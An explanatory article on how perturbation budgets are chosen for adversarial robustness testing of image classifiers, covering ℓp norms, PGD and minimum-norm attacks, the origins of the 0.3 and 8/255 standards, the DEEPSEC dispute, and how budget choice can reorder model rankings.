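# Setting perturbation thresholds for robustness evaluation of neural networks

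## What is a perturbation budget, and what does it decide?

Robustness evaluation tests whether a neural network keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. The tester takes inputs with known answers, alters each one within a fixed limit, and counts how many the network still answers correctly. That limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon).

A robustness score means little without its perturbation budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested a small image network that still classified 62% of test pictures correctly when each colour value could move by 1/255 of its range. Raising only the budget lowered this figure to 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255.

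The network in that test is a classifier, a function that takes an input, scores every label in a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. It receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, so image budgets are often written as fractions with a denominator of 255. A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of 3,072 numbers that the tester adds to the picture x to get x + δ.

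An adversarial example is an input perturbed to make a model fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for x if the distance between them is at most ε and the model gets x′ wrong. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't change the true label. If the budget ε is large enough to turn an image of a cat into one of a dog, an output counted as an error may be correct.

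Natural noise is degradation that nobody chose in order to fool the model, such as blur from an out-of-focus camera, frost on the lens, or noise from a sensor in low light. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test with 15 such corruptions at five severity levels each, where the severity level serves as the budget. Tests of natural noise average accuracy over many corrupted pictures, whereas adversarial tests look for the worst change within the limit. Averaging can almost entirely hide rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure.

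Every robustness test needs a perturbation budget, which limits how far the input can change, and a failure criterion, which defines which change in the output or the accuracy counts as a robustness failure. Image benchmarks mostly count any wrong label, but a tester might count only a change to one chosen label (a targeted attack), and the makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) separates counting wrong answers from counting changed answers. An image that the model misclassifies before any perturbation is a failure at ε = 0 under the first method but not under the second. A later section covers how far accuracy must drop before a tester should declare failure.

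### Measuring the size of a change

A budget of 0.5 is meaningless until someone says 0.5 of what. Image research nearly always answers with an ℓp norm, which turns the list δ into one number:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows the largest entry dominates, so ℓ∞ is simply the largest change to any one value. The ℓ0 "norm" falls outside the formula and counts how many values changed at all. (Some authors count pixels instead. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs.)

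The four measures disagree about what is small. Here are three perturbations of a 32×32 colour image, with values on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 100 values move by 0.05 each | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. These are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the next section covers their origin. The first perturbation in the table just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but its ℓ2 length is 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and its ℓ1 size is eight times the ℓ1 budget. The second fits the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. The third fits only the ℓ1 budget. With an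 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each.

For the same ε, the ℓ∞ test is the hardest of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests. Göpfert and colleagues derive this from the inequalities ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1. Any change with ℓ2 length at most ε also has ℓ∞ size at most ε, so a model that is robust to every change in the ℓ∞ set is also robust to every change in the ℓ2 set. Testers use a different ε for each norm, which limits the practical value of this result. Perfect robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness in ℓ2 only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual 0.5.

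These norms make the test precise, but none of them measures what a person sees, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but still defend it, arguing that a model which fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. If even one allowed perturbation causes a misclassification, the input counts as an error.

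There is a convenient way to write this down. For each input xᵢ, let δ*(xᵢ) be the smallest perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly. If the model is already wrong, δ* is zero. The robust accuracy over N inputs is then

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with ‖δ*(xᵢ)‖p > ε) / N

The robustness curve plots ρ(ε) against ε. It starts at the ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and never rises, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Göpfert and colleagues, who introduced the curve under that name, plotted the complement, robust error, which starts at the ordinary error rate and rises.

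Suppose a test set has five images, and the smallest perturbations that fool the model have ℓ∞ sizes of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20, in 255ths. At a budget of 4/255, the model can be fooled on the first two images, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 8/255, it can also be fooled on the third, so robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy is also 40% at 6/255, because none of the five sizes falls between 6/255 and 8/255.

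The median of the same five distances, 5/255, summarizes robustness without a budget. It is the perturbation size at which the error curve crosses 50%. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports the median distance alongside error rates at fixed budgets. The mean is higher, at 7.6/255, because one image has a large distance. Neither the median nor the mean shows the shape of the curve, and when two models' curves cross, which model looks better depends on the budget.

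### How attacks search for a failure

All of this depends on δ*, which nobody knows for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, that computing exact robust accuracy under an ℓp budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore run search procedures called attacks, usually with full access to the network's weights.

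A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for a failure inside it. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. It works on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's score for the right label y gets worse, and it repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

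Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for the step size and Π for the projection.

If a single colour value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, the attack may change it to any value from 92 to 108.

1. PGD picks a random starting point inside the allowed range for every value in the picture. Suppose this one starts at 105.
2. It computes the gradient, which gives for each value the direction that raises the loss. It keeps only the sign, up or down, and moves every value by the step α. With a step of 2, an upward sign takes 105 to 107.
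3. The next upward step would reach 109, outside the range. The projection puts the value back at 108. A further clip keeps all values between 0 and 255.
4. After a set number of steps the attack stops, and the tester checks whether the label has changed.

For ℓ∞, the projection clips each value of the perturbation to the budget. For ℓ2, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length fits the budget. The random start lets the tester run the attack several times from different points, in case one run gets stuck.

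A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong answer. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) does this with a PGD-like search that adjusts its budget, ε, as it runs. The attack first estimates the distance to the decision boundary, where the label flips, by dividing the correct label's lead over the next-highest label by the steepness of the gradient. If the lead is 2 points and the steepest slope is 100 points per unit of distance, the boundary should be about 0.02 away, or 5/255. Once the attack has crossed the boundary, it shrinks ε by a small fraction and tries again; if the image returns to the correct label, it increases ε a little. These fractions get smaller over time, so the search settles near the boundary, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found.

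One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image, and the tester can sort those distances to draw the whole robustness curve. One run of PGD gives a single point on the curve, so the tester must run it again for each further budget or search over budgets image by image. However, *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, notes that minimum-norm attacks have a harder problem to solve, since they must find a failure and also make it small.

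Both kinds can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it. A successful attack proves that the model fails within the budget, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. In the five-image example, if the attack misses the smallest perturbation for the third image and returns 10/255 instead of 5/255, the tester reports 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 when the true figure is 40%, and a median distance of 9/255 instead of 5/255.

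The size of this error varies widely in real tests. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with increasing effort, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% under a single gradient step to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The error was far larger for defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but according to Croce and colleagues that bound is often well below the true value, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification. A reported robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, norm and budget.

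### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The budget also enters the making of models. Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a game between two players,

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

in which the inner player looks for the worst perturbation within ε and the outer player adjusts the weights against it. The method costs ordinary accuracy: their wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean pictures after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. It also ties the model to the ε of its training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network held up well to its training budget of 0.3 and dropped sharply just beyond it. A tester who picks 0.3 and one who picks 0.35 would describe that network very differently.

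Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though the model misclassifies nearby inputs. The gradient may be zero, random or misleading, so PGD misses those inputs and the model looks robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven, not including adversarial training, depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within the perturbation budget each defence's designers had set.

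Varying the budget is one of the better ways to catch masking. Attack success should rise as ε grows and reach 100% when ε is unlimited. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is above that limit.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that had scored 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a standard package of attacks. They replaced the component that masked the gradients with a plain average, attacked this easier copy while averaging over the defence's randomness, and tested the resulting images on the original defence, where robust accuracy fell to 11%. In an earlier version of their report, each stage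 of the attack measured its 8/255 budget from the previous stage's output, so the final images could lie up to ten times too far from the originals. In the corrected PGD attack, one script saves the finished images to disk, and a second evaluates them separately against the original defence and data.

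## Where do the standard budgets come from?

The usual budgets for images go back to a few papers from 2014 to 2018. These papers give reasons for some of their numbers, but not for the two that became standard, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

### Early reasons: precision, legibility and visibility

The earliest argument was based on the precision of the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range. If every value changes by less than that, the file can't record the difference, so a classifier shouldn't respond to it. Their demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used ε = 0.007, which was the size of the smallest bit after the network converted the image to its own numerical scale. Applied strictly, this argument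 rules out budgets above 1/255, but every ℓ∞ budget now in common use is larger.

For MNIST, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a budget of 0.25 and justified it differently. The digits are almost binary, with each pixel recording either ink or no ink. A budget of 0.25 lets a blank pixel rise from 0 to 0.25 and an inked one fall from 1 to 0.75, which still leaves a gap of 0.5 between them, and the paper reports that people read such images without difficulty. A single gradient step of that size made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test digits and a stronger network 89.4%.

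They set their CIFAR-10 budget at 0.1 and gave no reason for it. They measured it on preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the colour range. Others later quoted the number without mentioning the preprocessing.

Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) considered what people can see when choosing a budget. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. Their single-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, did little further damage up to 32, and brought accuracy close to zero at 128, where people couldn't recognise the pictures either. They used budgets of 16 or below for the rest of their experiments, for two reasons. The first, and the only one relevant to what a classifier should withstand, was that people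 perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. The second was that attacks already succeed often within that range.

The same range reappeared in Google Brain's contest for NIPS 2017, which had 107 defences and 156 attacks in its final round. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that the organisers split the pictures into batches of 100 and drew each batch's budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They told each attack its budget and clipped any picture that exceeded it. A defence therefore couldn't specialise in one budget, but its score mixed the results of four different tests. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on a later contest with limits from 4 to 16, says the limit was meant to keep the distortions "visually imperceptible". The smallest budget in the 2017 contest, 4/255, is now customary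 for ImageNet.

### How 0.3 and 8/255 took hold

Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity between images. They took the ℓ∞ limit from earlier work as a natural choice and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. They trained and tested with a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, where they range from 0 to 255, without explaining either number. On the 0 to 255 scale, the MNIST limit is 76.5, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit.

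If a digit were purely black and white, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would restore the original after any perturbation smaller than 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, for example, blank pixels would stay at or below 0.3 and inked ones at or above 0.7. The argument from ink can therefore be extended to 0.3, but it gives no reason to choose 0.3 over any other budget below 0.5.

A different rationale for the MNIST budget of 0.3 appeared after the budget had been chosen. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and training failed at every value above 0.3. Failure was inevitable from 0.5 upwards, because an attacker can turn every image the same grey. Only the failure at 0.4 is informative, and it shows a limit of one network and one training method rather than how much a digit can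 change and still be recognizable.

The closest thing to a reason for 8/255 is the limit of 16/255 that Kurakin and colleagues chose based on visibility, but they chose it for ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10's. Convenience probably better explains why 8/255 spread. Mądry and colleagues released their networks, and Croce and colleagues report that researchers commonly tried new attacks on those networks and on one other public set. Anyone attacking a model built for 8/255 would naturally use the same budget.

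### The DEEPSEC dispute

By 2019 the standard budgets were so well established that departing from them drew public criticism. Ling and colleagues had presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at a leading security conference. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected to much of its method, including its budgets. DEEPSEC tested CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual size, and some experiments went up to 0.6.

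At a budget of 0.6, the test is no longer meaningful. A black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.6 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.4, so an attacker can set any pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can therefore replace a picture with a faint version of any other picture, and the original label no longer applies.

The objection to 0.1 concerned the limits stated for several of the defences. Mądry and colleagues, for example, claimed robustness for their adversarial training on CIFAR-10 only up to about 0.031. DEEPSEC tested that defence at more than three times its limit, and against ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks that it was never meant to stop. It then averaged the results across norms. Carlini pointed out that a score of 60% robustness in DEEPSEC therefore corresponded to an attacker who picks an ℓ∞ attack half the time, an ℓ2 attack 45% of the time and an ℓ0 attack 5% of the time, which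 no real attacker would do.

The DEEPSEC team replied in a 2019 thread on the project's GitHub page, *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful*. They argued that the literature had no uniform standard, that published budgets ranged from 0 to 32 on the 255 scale, and that Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 for CIFAR-10. They said they had included the larger values only for comparison with 0.1. They also noted that Mądry and colleagues had trained at 8 but plotted results up to 30.

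Carlini answered with a list of recent CIFAR-10 papers. Three used a budget of 8, one used 4 for its iterative attacks, one used values of about 2 and 3, and the others covered a range or set no bound. He did not object to papers that covered a range, but he argued that a benchmark with only one main budget should choose a representative one. He also said that the paragraph in Goodfellow and colleagues described a test of the linearity of networks, not of the quality of a defence. He asked twice for a justification of 0.6, and the thread ends with his second request.

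Carlini was clearly right to object to perturbations of 0.5 and above. His case against 0.1 is more mixed. He wrote that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of that size, but he gave no measurements, and otherwise he relied on what other papers did. The precedent cited in favour of 0.1 was weaker still, because Goodfellow and colleagues had applied that value to preprocessed data, a point that neither side raised. The strongest objection is that it is unfair to rank defences by testing them beyond their stated limits without saying so, and this holds wherever 8/255 came from. A tester who has reason to expect changes of 0.1 may still want to know how each model performs under them.

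DEEPSEC used oversized budgets, which make defences look weaker. It also built its attacks against an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, which makes defences look stronger. Readers can't tell from the published scores which error was larger.

### RobustBench and the present values

When Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench, they listed DEEPSEC's large perturbations among the mistakes to avoid and chose test conditions that match those used in training. They fixed the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They took these values from the literature, on the understanding that earlier researchers had chosen them so that no allowed change should alter the true label. That criterion is sensible, but Croce and colleagues did not derive the values from it themselves.

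The table lists the standard budgets for all three norms. To make them comparable, it also gives the change to each pixel value when an attacker spreads the whole budget evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 budget | Change per value | ImageNet budget | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 | 1.0/255 | 40 | 0.07/255 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 |
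| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 |

No single rule could have produced these budgets. The perturbation allowed per input value on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, about six-sevenths in ℓ2, and roughly a fifteenth in ℓ1. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores at "the standard budget" therefore come from tests of different severity, and the size of the difference depends on the norm.

A fixed budget has made progress easy to follow within one dataset and norm. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy in 2017. The leader of the RobustBench ranking in 2021 kept 66.56% under a stronger set of attacks, and classified 92.23% of unperturbed images correctly. The next two entries kept 65.87% and 64.58% under attack, so about two percentage points separated the top three.

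### How often researchers justify or vary the budget

Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single budget, five used a few arbitrary budgets, and only five examined a wide range. Of those last five, three studied randomized smoothing, which yields a certified distance for each input, and one derived an error bound that depends on the budget. Only the remaining paper measured a full range empirically without a method that supplied it.

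Risse and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had given reasons for the canonical values. This is a little overstated, since there were early arguments for 0.25 on MNIST and for a ceiling of 16 on ImageNet, but it fits the values that remained in use. Three years later, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, also could not find a rigorous justification for the usual budgets. They concluded that robust accuracy at a preset budget is often a bad measure and recommended minimum-norm attacks instead.

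### What a budget is for

Whether an unexplained budget is a problem depends on the purpose of the test, because each purpose calls for a different kind of budget. In their 2019 guide to evaluation, Carlini and colleagues distinguished three purposes: defending a system against attackers, finding its worst-case behaviour, and measuring machine learning's progress towards human abilities.

If the aim is defence, the budget should describe what an attacker can do and would want to do. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons must at minimum outline one realistic case in which those rules apply.

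Realistic attacks often call for budgets other than the standard ones. One example in the report on the NIPS contest is a spammer who alters an image to get past a filter. The spammer can add visible noise as long as people can still read the advertisement, so the natural limit is legibility, which may be well above 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues mention another case in their 2016 paper, an attack on face recognition with specially printed glasses frames. That attacker can change only the pixels on the frames but can change them a great deal. A suitable budget would restrict where the changes fall, whereas a small ℓ∞ limit would rule out the attack.

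Researchers can use worst-case testing to study rare accidents even when there is no attacker. The budget should then reflect the disturbances the system will meet, such as sensor error. Goodfellow and colleagues' precision argument applies here.

A robustness test used to track scientific progress measures whether a model's predictions stay the same under changes that people ignore. The budget must therefore be small enough that people still give the original label. Within that range, one value may work about as well as another, provided that everyone uses the same one.

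### A shared number or a justified one

The main argument for a shared budget, even an arbitrary one, is that it lets readers compare a result from 2017 with one from 2021 without rerunning either model. It also prevents a team from choosing the budget at which its own model wins. Risse and colleagues found that rankings can reverse when the budget changes.

A common budget also makes extraordinary claims easy to spot, though not to verify. The designers of the SABRE defence reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. Others in the field could see how large an improvement this was because the budget was standard. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced the result to a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0%.

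However, a shared budget supports only the comparison it was set for. Developers train for the value they expect to be judged on, and a model can do well at that value but badly just above it, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did above 0.3. A company also can't tell from a score of 66.56% at 8/255 whether a model is safe to deploy unless someone has shown that the disturbances or attacks the model will face are about that size, and the long use of 8/255 is not evidence of this.

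For comparing training methods, the customary values are good enough, and a new one would need a strong reason because it would make results harder to compare with earlier work. For a claim about a particular system, whoever picks the budget has to explain the choice. These two needs conflict less than the dispute over DEEPSEC might suggest, because a researcher can plot the whole robustness curve and mark 8/255 on it, which keeps the comparison with earlier work and lets readers find the result at the budget they care about.

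## Does the choice of budget change which model looks more robust?

The choice of budget changes which model ranks higher only if the models' robustness curves cross. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the budget affects only the size of the gap between them.

Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that both separate a small set of points perfectly. One has a smooth boundary that passes very close to half the points and far from the rest. The other has a winding boundary that is a moderate distance from all of them. At a budget of ε, the smooth classifier has a robust error of 50% and the winding one has 0%. At 2ε, the smooth classifier still has 50%, but the winding one has 100%.

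They also proved that such reversals can happen any number of times. For any two finite sets of budgets with no value in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set and the other does at every budget in the second.

The proof places all the data on a line. Suppose classifier A should win at budgets 1 and 3, and classifier B at 2 and 4. All points of class 0 lie to the left of −5 and all points of class 1 to the right of 5. A switches its answer from 0 to 1 at −5 and B switches at 5, so both are right about every unperturbed point. Every class 1 point is more than 10 away from A's boundary, so with budgets up to 4 only class 0 points can make A fail. In the same way, only class 1 points can make B fail. Whoever builds the dataset can therefore shape the two curves independently. Put two class 0 points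 at a distance of 1.5 from A's boundary and two at 3.5, then put one class 1 point at 0.5 from B's boundary and two at 2.5:

| Budget | Points A gets wrong (of 7) | Points B gets wrong (of 7) | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | B |

A longer list of budgets only requires more data points. Because the data are artificial, the theorem doesn't show how often the ranking of real networks changes with the budget.

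### Crossings between real networks

Risse and colleagues looked for crossings among five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and different training. These are their robust errors under ℓ∞ attacks, so lower is better:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Training with a provable loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
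| Margin training plus adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin training for several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

At 1/255, adversarial training has the lowest error, 0.38 against 0.43 for the provable loss, which penalises an upper bound on the worst case. By 4/255 the provable loss has the lower error of the two, and at 8/255 adversarial training has the highest error of the four robust methods, 0.92 against 0.73. All three budgets are within the range that other papers use for CIFAR-10.

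With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on each figure is at most about half a percentage point. The gaps of 5 and 19 points between adversarial training and the provable loss are far too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 0.92 and 0.91 could be. But the table compares only one network per method, so it is better evidence about these networks than about the methods.

Some crossings occur at budgets that few testers would care about. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a later variant, on CIFAR-10, with both networks trained at 8/255. TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255), a reversal that matters only to testers who expect changes that large. Neither of the usual summaries showed the reversal, because TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% at 8/255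 under one iterative attack and also had the larger median distance.

A crossing in one norm may also be absent in another. Risse and colleagues show this for linear classifiers, whose boundary is the set of inputs with wᵀx + b = 0. The ℓp distance from an input x to that boundary is

|wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Changing the norm changes only the denominator, so it rescales the whole curve along the budget axis by a factor that depends on the weights w. If a classifier uses just one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are equal. If it weights all of them equally, its ℓ∞ distances are about 1/55 of its ℓ2 distances. Two curves that cross in ℓ2 can therefore shrink by such different factors that they no longer cross in ℓ∞.

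### Fitting to the training budget

Adversarial training at a budget of ε does not optimize a network to withstand perturbations larger than ε. In the extreme case, after training at 8/255, the smallest perturbation that causes an error could be 9/255 for every image. The network would then have 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 0% at 10/255.

Risse and colleagues found possible traces of this in networks that combined margin training with adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the robustness curves change slope at around the training budget of 0.1. They suggest that the training may have pushed the decision boundaries just past this threshold, which would lower the robust error without making the network behave more like a person. They don't describe such a change for CIFAR-10, where the training budget was 2/255, or for a set of German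 traffic signs, where it was 4/255.

A bend in the curve is only weak evidence of fitting to the training budget, because each dataset had only one such budget. The evidence would be much stronger if the bend moved with the training budget. Whatever the cause, a test at the training budget alone would not show the bend, or the sharp drop in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Thirty defences at ten budgets

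Scionis and colleagues examined the problem on a larger scale in July 2026. They took 20 robust models for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet from RobustBench and the models' original sources, and tested each on 1,000 images. To see how much the ranking depends on the budget, they ran AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench ranking, at ten budgets. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved at least two.

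Rankings can exaggerate the differences between models, because many models have similar accuracy. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, the top two models kept 54.1% and 54.0% accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks in the study, a difference of one image. At very large budgets, every model's accuracy approaches zero, so the whole ranking can depend on a few images.

The results also appear to conflict. Scionis and colleagues plot two pairs of models that swap places beyond the standard budget, and they describe one of these as the only ℓ∞ case they observed. But for ten models to move two places each, at least ten different pairs must swap at some budget, ignoring ties. The mismatch is partly because the plot covers only reversals above the standard budget, while the count of places covers the whole range of budgets tested. Below 4/255, a model with high ordinary accuracy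 can lead and then fall behind as the budget grows. The models' scores over the whole curve suggest that this may not fully explain the conflict.

### Scoring the whole curve

To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues score each model by the area under its robustness curve. They compare this area with that of an imaginary best model, the defence frontier. For each image x, the frontier takes the largest distance that any model f in the pool achieves:

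d*(x) = max over f of d_f(x)

Here d_f(x) is the smallest perturbation that the attacks found against model f. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

DOI(f) = ∫₀ᴱ ρ_f(ε) dε / ∫₀ᴱ ρ*(ε) dε

where ρ_f is the model's robustness curve, ρ* is the frontier's, and E is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A score of 100% would mean that no other model in the pool did better at any budget on the curve, which in practice requires one model to be the best on every image.

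The area under the curve is the mean distance, because an image with distance d counts as correct at every budget below d and at none above it, and so contributes d to the total. The DOI is therefore a model's mean distance divided by the frontier's.

Take the five-image example from the first section as model A and add a model B. The distances are in 255ths:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean |
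|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 7.6 |
| Model B | 3 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Frontier | 3 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 10.2 |

A has a DOI of 7.6/10.2, or 75%, and B has 69%. At a budget of 8/255, however, B keeps 60% accuracy and A only 40%. A scores higher on the index because of one image that is very hard to attack.

The index also changes the order of real models. This table gives some of the larger differences, with the model labels that Scionis and colleagues use and each model's place in brackets:

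| Model | Trained against | Tested on | Robust accuracy at the standard budget | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C19 | ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 70.3% (5th) | 59.5% (8th) |
| C8 | ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 62.2% (14th) | 73.9% (3rd) |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 58.9% (15th) | 60.4% (7th) |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 67.9% (1st) | 83.8% (2nd) |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66.7% (3rd) | 87.7% (1st) |
| I3 | ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 54.1% (1st) | 75.0% (4th) |
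| I9 | ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 54.0% (2nd) | 83.9% (1st) |

C8 rises from 14th to third, presumably because its accuracy falls slowly beyond the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

If a model leads at one budget but has a smaller area, its curve must fall below its rival's at some other budget. In the ℓ∞ rows, I3 leads at 4/255 but comes fourth on the index, so its curve must cross those of all three models above it. C6's curve must also cross C4's. There are therefore several crossings, and the claim of a single crossing can hold only if all the others lie below the standard budgets. The scores alone are not enough to locate the crossings.

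The DOI ranking is mostly stable when attacks search harder. When Scionis and colleagues raised the attacks' effort from 4,000 to 12,000 passes through the model per image, the order stayed exactly the same in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm. This stability does not show whether an average over all budgets is the right thing to measure.

It doesn't remove the choice of norm either. C6 ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ but 16th under ℓ2, 14th under ℓ1 and 13th under ℓ0. Producing a single ranking still requires combining such results. MultiRobustBench, a public CIFAR-10 ranking that covers several kinds of attack, ranks models separately by their average and worst performance.

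### Where should the area stop?

In the five-image example, A's lead depends on the largest budget included in the area under the curve. If the curve stops at 16/255, the last image counts as 16 instead of 20, which lowers A's mean to 6.8, below B's 7.0. If it stops at 30/255, A leads again.

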